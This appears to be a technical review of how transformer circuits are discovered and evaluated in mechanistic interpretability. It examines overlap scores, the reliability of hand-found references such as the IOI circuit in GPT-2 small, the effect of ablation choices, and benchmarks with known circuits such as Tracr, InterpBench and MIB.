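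Overlap alone isn't enough to determine whether two variants use the same mechanism. The median similarity was 0.45 for the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's variant, and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. In the largest Pythia model, circuits that seemed to share one mechanism had a similarity of only 0.37. These studies used different models and search methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no obvious cut-off between variants that share a mechanism and variants that don't.

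A circuit can also have low overlap because the prompts used to find it mix two mechanisms. The same study searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found on addition alone, but only 43% of its edges were in the addition circuit. The two circuits are the same size, so if the addition circuit were the reference, the mixed circuit's Jaccard similarity to it would be only about 0.27.

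The choice of graph has a similar effect. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were highly consistent within a task, while circuits made of individual neurons were much less consistent. How stable a model's circuit seems can therefore depend on how finely researchers divide the model.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can measure noise in a search by repeating it and changing only the random seed, but this can't show whether the model is redundant. If the model has an OR gate, a random search will keep different edges on different runs, and the result will look like noise. To establish redundancy, researchers need to remove each alternative separately and then both together. In the toy model, removing either path leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0.

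The closest evidence in a language model comes from Chen and colleagues, who removed one or two edges from the same gate. Their result supports redundancy at individual points in the IOI circuit, but doesn't show that two complete circuits exist. The XOR experiment rules out search noise and differences in the data, so it shows that several circuits can fit one behaviour, though only in a tiny network.

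*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* separates noise from the effect of prompts better than the other studies, because it repeats the search within each condition and tests the circuits across conditions. The study of task variants can show that a circuit fails on different prompts, and it accounts for random variation in the test scores. But it compares only one circuit per variant, so its overlap figures may include some search noise.

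### Comparisons with a hand-found reference

Nearly all of these overlap figures compare discovered circuits with each other. There is much less direct evidence of a faithful circuit that overlaps little with a hand-found reference. The clearest example is CD-T's IOI circuit in the CircuitKIT comparison, but that circuit is so large that it probably contains many of the reference heads missing from its top 15 nodes. The gate analysis by Chen and colleagues uses the hand-found circuit to identify the roles of heads, not to measure overlap.

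The two circuits from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* provide stronger evidence, even without a direct comparison. Two circuits that share few edges can't both closely match the same reference. Call the circuits A and B and the reference R, and write |A ∩ R| for the number of edges that A and R share. Then

|A ∩ R| + |B ∩ R| ≤ |R| + |A ∩ B|.

Circuits A and B share 96 edges, so at most 96 of the IOI reference's 1,041 edges belong to both. Adding the number of edges each circuit shares with the reference counts only those edges twice, so the sum is at most 1,041 + 96 = 1,137. At least one circuit therefore shares no more than 568 edges with the reference. Its recall is at most 0.55, and its Jaccard similarity is at most 0.35.

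This limit applies to any reference with 1,041 edges, so correcting mistakes in the hand-found circuit would remove it only if the number of edges also changed. At least one circuit with 100% accuracy on IOI must therefore have fairly low overlap with the reference. But that accuracy only means that the circuit ranked the right name first when everything else was set to zero, so its logit difference may still differ from GPT-2 small's.

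## How reliable are the hand-found circuits?

An overlap score depends on the reference circuit as much as on the search. Researchers worked out the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits by hand to explain how a model does a task, and Conmy and colleagues later used them as references for scoring circuit searches. To do this, they had to make decisions that the original studies had left open, and at least one of the resulting edge lists reproduces its model's behaviour badly.

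### Tracing the IOI circuit backward

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back towards the input using path patching. This technique replaces one head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along direct routes from that head to a chosen target. A direct route can pass through MLPs but not through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names.

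With the logits as the target, replacing the signals of three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attend mainly to the name that appears once ("Mary") and copy it to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. Replacing the signals of two other heads, the negative name movers, increased the logit difference.

Tracing the name movers' queries next led to four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John". Tracing the inputs of those heads led to duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect that "John" has appeared before, and then to the previous token heads that the induction heads rely on.

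Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated for the loss. They added the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the logits after the removal to the circuit and called them backup name movers, although only four of the eight closely resembled name movers.

The final circuit has 26 heads, each at one token position, which is 1.1% of all possible head-position pairs. What it includes depends partly on judgement, because the researchers had to decide which effects were large enough to count and which inputs were worth tracing. For example, they didn't trace the name movers' keys because they expected the keys to contain little information about the task.

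They also left every MLP running. GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any one MLP other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. The MLPs are therefore necessary, but the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

### Greater-Than and Docstring

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small. According to Conmy and colleagues, Hanna's team contrasted prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with prompts that don't rule out any two-digit ending. The team concluded that MLPs in the late layers compare the two years, then looked for the earlier heads and MLPs that identify the starting year.

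For Docstring, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) identified eight heads and tested them as a group, with every connection between them included. They also suggested which connections mattered most, but had no software for testing individual connections, so they published that part of the circuit untested.

### From diagrams to edge lists

The path-patching experiments on IOI treated MLPs as part of the route between two heads. In an edge list, every MLP is a node with its own edges, so Conmy and colleagues added every connection between the 26 heads and the MLPs. The published list of heads implies 690 such connections, about two-thirds of the 1,041 edges in the reference. Most of the IOI reference therefore consists of edges that nobody had tested individually, and a search that found every link between the heads but few of the links to MLPs would have low recall.

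The edge list also drops the token positions, so it includes an S-inhibition head at every position, whereas the original circuit includes it only at the last word of the prompt.

For the Greater-Than circuit, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had included the edges from every earlier component that feeds the queries of certain heads in the middle layers. Those edges would have made up more than half of the list, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs. A search that found the others would be penalized, even though the original study had included them.

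Later papers don't agree on the size of these references. Geng and colleagues count 963 edges for IOI instead of 1,041, and 235 for Greater-Than instead of 262. Neither paper explains the difference, but it probably comes from how the edges are counted. Miller and colleagues mention that the original ACDC software counts some "direct computation" edges that their own software, AutoCircuit, leaves out. If these edges link each head's query, key and value inputs to the head itself, there should be three per head. The IOI counts differ by 78, which is three times 26. The two published edge counts for the whole of GPT-2 small, 32,923 and 32,491, differ by 432, which is three times the model's 144 heads. Both IOI counts therefore seem to describe the same circuit.

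### How well the edge lists perform

Conmy and colleagues tested each reference circuit by replacing the signals on all other edges with signals from corrupted prompts. The IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The Greater-Than circuit had a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84%.

The Docstring list did much worse:

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Mean logit difference |
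|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| The eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| The edge list used as the reference | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with a high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with a low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

A negative logit difference means that the circuit scores a wrong variable name above the right one on average. Yet among the language tasks, ACDC's overlap score was highest on Docstring, with an AUC of 0.98. The 34-edge ACDC circuit closely matches the reference circuit and is about as bad at the task. The 258-edge circuit behaves much more like the model, but its precision can't exceed 37 / 258, or about 14%, because the reference has only 37 edges.

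Two of the eight Docstring heads weren't relevant to the task, and Conmy and colleagues left them out of the edge list. ACDC found a head outside the eight that Heimersheim and Janiak had later added to improve performance. An evaluation that used the original eight as its reference would count that correct discovery as an error.

When Conmy and colleagues introduced the overlap test, they warned that the reference circuits probably included extraneous edges and missed more important ones, since people had found the circuits by hand and often reported gaps in their own understanding. Their IOI results contain a possible example. With a low threshold, ACDC returned a circuit of 443 edges that included several heads Wang and colleagues had not documented. The overlap score counts these heads as mistakes, but it can't show whether the search or the reference is wrong.

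### Where the 87% comes from

The usual evidence for the IOI circuit is that it recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues examined how much this figure depends on the test. They list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, or learned features |
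| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, or random noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean signals in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

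Wang and colleagues' diagram shows 26 heads joined by particular connections, but they tested the circuit by ablating nodes, which kept every connection between those heads, including those missing from the diagram. When Miller and colleagues ablated the missing connections too, the score rose substantially. In the test that most closely matches the diagram, which ablates edges at specific token positions, the median prompt scored well over 100%. Some of the missing connections must therefore lower the logit difference in the node test. A score that far above 100% also means that the circuit matches the model poorly, and Miller and colleagues suggest that it would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in their circuit.

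Other changes also moved the score. Using values from single prompts instead of means clearly lowered it for nodes, but the difference for edges was not statistically significant. Ignoring token positions also lowered it, and averaging over more three-name prompts to compute the means raised it. The circuit did better on prompts that mention "John" first than on prompts that mention "Mary" first.

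Scores varied enormously between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so an average near 87% doesn't mean the circuit recovers about 87% on a typical prompt.

The Docstring circuit was just as sensitive. Under edge ablation, it scored much better when edges were replaced with mean values than with values from other prompts. Scores dropped when the test kept the heads only at the positions Heimersheim and Janiak specified, which suggests that much of the circuit's computation happens at other positions.

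### Different scores for the same circuit

Two 2026 papers retested the IOI reference circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues kept the 26 heads at their original positions and left the MLPs running. They scaled the logit difference so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. In the second paper, Geng and colleagues used the 963-edge list and counted how often the circuit and the model predicted the same name.

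| Study | Circuit | Replacement values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads at their positions | Means over a few prompts per template | 87% of the model's logit difference |
| Conmy and colleagues | 1,041 edges | Another prompt | 79% of the model's logit difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 26 heads at their positions | Means over 128 prompts | Faithfulness of 0.956 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 26 heads at their positions | Another prompt | Faithfulness of 0.644 |
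| Geng and colleagues | 963 edges | Another prompt | Same answer on 99% of prompts |

The two results from Zhang and colleagues differ only in the replacement values. A signal from one other prompt contains information about that prompt's names and can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Averaging over many prompts cancels out most of that information. Miller and colleagues found an extreme case in a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with mean values, it was right about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, but it was never right when they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

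This may also help explain why Zhang and colleagues, who averaged over many more prompts, got 0.956 while Wang and colleagues got 87%. The two scores also have different zero points, so the comparison is only approximate.

Zhang and colleagues' 26-head version matched the model's answer on about 91% of prompts, and Geng and colleagues' 963-edge version matched it on 99%. Both groups took their replacement values from other prompts, so those values can't explain the difference. The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it either, because Geng and colleagues tested only prompts in which the name to be predicted comes first, and those were the harder ones in Miller and colleagues' node tests. The use of edges instead of nodes is a more likely reason, because it also raised the score in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

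The 79% and 99% are compatible because a circuit can lose a fifth of the logit difference and still pick the same name. Docstring leaves much less room for error because the full model's average logit difference is only 0.48 and there are many names to choose from. The 24-edge Docstring reference that Geng and colleagues tested agreed with the model on only 34% of prompts. Restoring all the connections between the eight heads, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raised agreement to about 44%. Replacing the other signals with mean values instead of values from another prompt raised it to about 62%.

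### Is there a correct circuit to find?

Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit for a set of prompts depends on the choice of ablation. Their main example is tracr-xproportion, the compiled model that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the token positions from it. Those positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with its value from another prompt doesn't affect the computation, and a search that ablates this way will remove the edge. Replacing the signal with zeros erases the positions and breaks the computation, so a search that uses zeros will keep the edge.

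Conmy and colleagues included this edge in the reference but ran their main searches with replacement values from other prompts. This mismatch explains why ACDC scored 0.679 on this model, but a perfect 1.000 when they replaced values with zeros instead. Miller and colleagues changed the reference, keeping only the edges that matter when the replacement values come from other prompts. They also adapted SP and HISP to choose edges rather than nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuits of both compiled models perfectly.

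Both versions of the reference are right, but for different definitions of the task. The version with the extra edge applies if the task includes working out token positions, and the other applies if the positions are given. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for IOI, where zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it only has to choose between names.

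Some circuits are still better than others. In the compiled models, the question has a definite answer once it is fully specified, and the searches find it. Miller and colleagues also consider some of the six choices constrained. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, their test should use those positions.

Overlap scores on IOI depend on several of these choices. Wang and colleagues found their heads by patching a few paths at a time with values from three-name prompts, then tested the whole circuit with mean ablation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov searched with prompts in which only the second "John" had changed, so the first two names stayed the same. A search on those prompts could correctly leave out components that the three-name prompts reveal, which would lower its recall.

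### What the 26 heads leave out

Wang and colleagues did not include all 26 heads for the sake of faithfulness. They also tested a simpler circuit with about half as many heads, which left out all the backup and negative name movers and some of the heads that detect repetition. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46.

"Interpretability in the Wild" favors its 26-head circuit over a simpler one because the larger circuit did better on completeness. The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the logit differences that remain. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the two should match. The 26-head circuit passed when the heads removed were random sets or whole groups such as the name movers, while the simpler circuit didn't.

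Both circuits failed a harder version of the test. Wang and colleagues searched for the set of heads whose removal would produce the largest gap between the circuit and the model, building the set one head at a time. For the 26-head circuit, they found sets whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. The model can evidently do much of the task through heads outside the circuit. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

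Later work confirmed that the other heads matter. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, using replacement values from three-name prompts. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact and hurt when it is ablated. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raised it by 1.08 in the second.

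Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had seen something similar with edges. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, Shi's team found that knocking out the whole model did less damage on IOI than knocking out the circuit alone. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

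### The model's mistakes

An average can also hide prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree, as Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso pointed out in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). A circuit that explains the model should also make the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues looked for disagreements on prompts the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 IOI prompts.

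The IOI reference circuit mostly doesn't reproduce the model's errors. With mean ablation, it gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the other 84.8% of those errors, the circuit gave the right answer. This barely affects the faithfulness score of 0.956, because the model gets fewer than 1% of prompts wrong.

One possible explanation is that the model makes its errors by small margins, so any small disturbance could flip them. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had given by a similar margin. The reference circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

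Using values from other prompts raised agreement on errors to 40.6%, but this probably doesn't mean the circuit is a better explanation. A circuit that guessed at random between the two names would match half the errors. Agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2% at the same time, so the circuit may have become noisier.

On Docstring, the model is wrong much more often, on about 35% of prompts. The eight-head reference had a faithfulness of 1.017 with means, close to the perfect score of 1, but it reproduced only 77% of the model's correct answers and 36% of its errors. Its average margin was close to the model's because margins that were too large on some prompts offset margins that were too small on others.

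#### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the heads that the IOI reference was missing. They searched 3,574 combinations of head and position for additions that reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers, and selected 63. On a separate test set with 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points on that set and by 0.85 points on another sample.

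Adding heads of any kind would reproduce some errors, so they also tried random additions with a matching structure. These reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the reference's output towards the repeated name reproduced only 20%. The chosen additions therefore contain information about when the model will fail.

Most of the recovered errors still run through heads already in the reference. The added heads change what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. When the researchers transferred only this changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit made 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors.

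The object in the sentence affected whether the model gave the right name. For instance, the model gave the wrong name in a sentence about giving someone a bone. Replacing the model's information about the object with information from the same sentence, but with "snack" instead of "bone", restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases.

A second route runs through the name movers' keys, the input that Wang and colleagues chose not to trace. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the name that appears once, which makes it harder for the name movers to retrieve that name. Transferring the changed keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

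These results suggest that the original study identified the main heads correctly but left out some of their inputs. Whether that is a serious fault depends on what the circuit is for. The additions put about 62 more head outputs into a circuit of 26, mainly to explain fewer than 1% of the model's answers. Someone studying how GPT-2 small usually picks the right name might reasonably leave them out, but they are needed to explain why it fails. An overlap score would count every added head that isn't in the reference as a false positive, even though the larger circuit matches the model better.

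### The case for the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues nevertheless call the IOI circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. They base this on how carefully Wang and colleagues studied it. Wang's team assigned each head a position and a role, and tested groups of heads together instead of relying on one ranking.

The design of the prompts made some of those heads visible. Suppose the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, so that "Mary and John ... John" becomes "John and Mary ... Mary". The second name in the sentence is still the one that repeats. The induction heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, so their signal hardly changes and patching them has little effect. If the corrupted prompt instead uses three different names, no name repeats and the signal disappears, so patching can reveal the heads.

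Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that when they noised with three-name prompts, all nine heads that detect repetition ranked among the model's top 26, and one induction head ranked second. With swapped names, all four induction heads would have dropped out of the top 26.

Even with the right prompts, no single ranking recovers the whole circuit. Noising underestimates heads that others can replace. One name mover has the largest effect of all 144 heads under denoising but ranks only 12th under noising. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. Denoising instead underestimates the repetition-detecting heads, leaving eight of the nine out of the top 26. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they knocked out the name movers as a group and then looked again.

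The gap between a head's noising and denoising effects also supports the published roles. The gap is negative for the name movers and most of the backup heads, and positive for the negative name movers and the heads that detect or act on repetition. Nobody had used this measure to define the groups, so the agreement is some evidence that the groups are real.

The support isn't uniform, though. Ablating the name movers barely changed the contributions of three of the four backup heads that most resemble them. "Backup" may be the wrong word for these three, although Wang and colleagues had measured only each head's direct effect on the logits, which is a narrower quantity.

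Wang and colleagues found some evidence for their explanation by using it to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, mentioning "Mary" a second time should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning "John" again instead lowered the share to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

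This evidence supports the 26 heads and their roles. It gives much less support to the 1,041 edges, most of which connect heads to MLPs that the original study didn't examine, and it doesn't cover Greater-Than or Docstring. The IOI reference is therefore more reliable for scoring nodes than for scoring edges. But an IOI circuit with a faithfulness of 0% still scored high on node overlap.

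## What happens when the true circuit is known?

When a discovered circuit disagrees with a hand-found one, either could be wrong. Researchers can remove this doubt by choosing the circuit first and building a model that follows it. They have done this by compiling a program into a transformer's weights and by training a transformer so that its parts behave as specified.

### Compiled models

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. Because the weights are compiled rather than trained, the programmer knows what every component does.

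Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, tracr-xproportion and tracr-reverse. In tracr-xproportion, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. In tracr-reverse, early components compute the length of the list and the position each token should come from, and the last head copies the tokens from those positions.

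ACDC did poorly on both with values from corrupted prompts, but with zeros it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

Miller and colleagues traced the low score on tracr-xproportion to an edge that carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. The problem is probably worse in tracr-reverse, where much of the circuit deals with positions. If the clean and corrupted lists have the same length, all those position signals match, so swapping them has no effect and ACDC removes the edges that carry them.

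*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero. Replacing activations with zeros therefore works well here, because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing and ACDC can discard an unused edge at any threshold. Trained models aren't mostly zeros, and on IOI in GPT-2 small, using zeros made ACDC's score much worse.

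Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over all the edges, also recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small but followed Conmy's team in using zeros for the compiled circuits, so their result doesn't show whether Edge Pruning would have done better than ACDC with corrupted values.

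So even with a correct reference, the overlap score depends on the ablation used in the search.

### Training a model to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with known circuits that were more like ordinary trained transformers, so they built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small models. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

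For each model, they start with a high-level model, usually the Tracr transformer, and a new transformer with extra attention heads. They match each component of the high-level model to a component in the same layer of the new one. The extra heads have no match, so they lie outside the circuit. Training then repeats three steps on pairs of inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the high-level model on the base input, but give one component the value it has on the source input. Make the same swap in the new transformer, and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to the high-level model's.
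2. Run the new transformer on the base input, but give one unmatched component its value from the source input. Adjust the weights so that the output stays correct for the base input.
3. Run the new transformer on the base input without any swap, and adjust the weights to make the output correct.

The first and third steps come from an earlier method called interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added the second step and called the result strict interchange intervention training.

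If the second step were left out, unmatched components could take part in the computation without penalty. Suppose the model must output 3x + 2. A matched node writes 3x + 2, and two unmatched nodes write x and −x. The model passes the first and third steps perfectly because the unmatched nodes always cancel. But swapping only the node that writes x changes the output, and the second step penalizes this.

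In the 16 main models and the IOI model, swapping an unmatched component never changed more than 9% of the answers and usually changed none. When Gupta and colleagues trained models without the second step, some unmatched components had large effects.

The second step swaps only one unmatched component at a time, so it still can't detect two that back each other up, like the two edges of an OR gate. For 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues gave each unmatched component a 50% chance of being swapped, so that many changed at once.

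The trained InterpBench models resemble ordinary transformers more closely than the compiled Tracr models do. On one task, the KL divergence between a model's weights and those of an ordinarily trained transformer was 0.16 for the InterpBench model and 6.87 for the Tracr one. The InterpBench models also respond to ablation more like ordinary models. When the researchers removed everything that ACDC had rejected at different thresholds, the InterpBench models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with the ordinary models' accuracy, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models.

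### A correct circuit can still be unfaithful

Gupta and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of each known circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. Many of the circuits did badly, even though each one is the reference and so overlaps with it perfectly.

The worst result came from the trained counterpart of tracr-xproportion. With mean ablation, none of its outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and with zero ablation, only 13% did. Almost all the mean-ablated outputs were within 0.5, but that is half the range of a proportion. With mean ablation, seven of the 14 models that classify tokens had an accuracy below 90%, the lowest being 63%, and two kept 100%.

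The training method may explain this. It swapped one unmatched component at a time, using values from real inputs, so the models never learned to work with all of those components replaced by means or zeros. The second step also allows an unmatched component to supply a constant that the circuit relies on, and zeroing the component removes that constant.

These results could therefore reflect a harsh test more than a wrong circuit. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the specified circuits may also not be entirely true. When they zeroed unmatched components one at a time, some had large effects, even though swapping them between inputs had almost none.

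### Which searches recover the known circuits?

On the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues compared the edge AUCs of ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing. ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. A randomly chosen AUC from ACDC's results would be higher than one from EAP's about 91% of the time, and higher than one from the original, node-based version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time.

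They conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The difference between them had a p-value of 0.10, but 16 models are too few to show that the two methods perform equally well.

The way the models were trained may also partly explain EAP's poor result. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right output on the validation data. Small gradients would hurt EAP more than EAP-IG, which also computes gradients at points away from the clean prompt. This may be less of a problem in ordinary language models, where Syed and colleagues found EAP competitive with ACDC.

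### Edge recovery and faithfulness in one benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses both kinds of score. For one model with a known circuit, it measures edge recovery by AUC. For GPT-2 small and three larger models, where nobody knows the true circuit, it uses two areas from its faithfulness curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so the best possible CMD is 0.

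Mueller and colleagues used Gupta's method to train the model with the known circuit themselves. The model has six layers with four heads each and follows a simplified IOI circuit. They included it partly because completeness is impractical to compute without knowing the true circuit. When the circuit is known, they can compute an edge AUC, which falls if a search ranks any of the circuit's edges too low.

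The table compares ten methods against random scores. Exact edge patching runs activation patching on every edge. Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask. Information flow routes use no patching and keep an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. Optimal ablation replaces a signal with a constant vector trained to do as little damage as possible.

| Method | Edge AUC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
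|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching with IG, neurons | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
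| Attribution patching, neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The most striking disagreement is over exact edge patching, which has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst edge AUC, well below random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it suffered because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately. Either problem could explain a mediocre AUC, but it isn't obvious how it would push the AUC below chance.

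The ablation used in the search matters again. EAP with mean ablation recovers the known circuit slightly better than EAP with corrupted values (0.78 versus 0.73), but its CMD on GPT-2 small is about ten times as large. Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted values to score better on faithfulness because the faithfulness test also uses them.

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between edge AUC and CMD, with low CMDs counting as good, is about 0 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for Qwen. Leaving out exact patching raises the GPT-2 small correlation to about 0.35. Edge recovery is therefore a weak indicator of which methods are faithful. EAP-IG with blended inputs, Mueller and colleagues' overall winner on CMD and CPR, is only tied for sixth on edge recovery.

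This comparison has a serious weakness because it changes both the model and the score. A method might recover edges well in the small trained model and find unfaithful circuits in GPT-2 small because the models are different. The edge AUCs also come from a single model. Random scores should give an AUC of about 0.5 but gave 0.44, so gaps of a few hundredths between methods may not mean much.

#### Later entries

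MIB became the basis of a shared task in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from several versions of EAP with those from Edge Pruning. A second team, Nikankin and colleagues, removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples and reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores. The third scored whole paths from input to output.

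The new methods mostly matched or improved on the earlier ones, but not everywhere. The method from Nikankin's team had a CMD of 0.01 on IOI in Qwen but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where EAP-IG had 0.14. The path method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen. The averaging method raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Averaged over all sizes, its circuits therefore scored more than twice as high on faithfulness as the full model, so a higher CPR doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the model.

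The new entries in the shared task improved faithfulness, but none has an edge-recovery score, so the task did not show whether they are any better at finding a known circuit.

### Discovered circuits that beat the known one

Geng and colleagues took the agreement test they had used on IOI and ran it on the known circuits of ten InterpBench models. Each circuit gave the same answer as its full model 97.3% to 100% of the time.

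They then ran four search methods 30 times on each model and cut every circuit to the same size as the known one. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100% agreement in seven models and at least 99.7% in the other three. On average, they beat the known circuit in nine models and tied with it in the tenth. EAP's circuits averaged at least 95.7% in eight models, but 59.1% in one and 25.8% in the model that divides every number in a list by the largest. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100% in that last model.

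If circuits of the same size agree with the model more often than the known circuit does, they can't be identical to it. The test doesn't measure how much they differ, and a circuit could reach 100% agreement by swapping a few of the known circuit's unimportant edges for useful ones. But a search that optimizes agreement won't necessarily return the exact circuit the designers specified.

The circuits in this test were also much larger than the programs they came from. InterpBench evaluates a circuit by its nodes and keeps everything those nodes send out. Geng and colleagues needed circuits made of edges, and found that copying the edges listed for a model could leave out signals that the node version preserves. They therefore kept every outgoing edge of every node in the circuit. This increased one model's circuit from 30 edges to 587, and the other nine from 9–20 edges to 72–177. The expanded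 circuits gave the same answers as the node versions at every position tested.

A large circuit makes high agreement easier to achieve. In the model with the 72-edge circuit, Geng and colleagues couldn't replace 54 of the circuit's edges because the model had fewer than 54 edges outside it. The circuit therefore contains more than half of the model's edges, so any discovered circuit of the same size must overlap with it.

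The expansion also casts doubt on edge scores for InterpBench models. The known nodes are a more reliable reference than the known edges, because the training specifies what the nodes compute but never tests individual edges. A matched component may therefore send useful information along an unlisted edge, which an overlap score would count as a mistake. If a search on the largest of these circuits returned all 587 edges, its precision against the 30 listed ones would be about 5%. Many of the 587 are probably unnecessary, so the number of edges that belong in the circuit may lie between 30 and 587.

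### How far the results apply to language models

InterpBench models have only a few layers, and each runs a single algorithm, so researchers can say which parts belong to the circuit. This also makes the circuit easier to find in some ways than one in a real language model, which uses the same components for many tasks at once.

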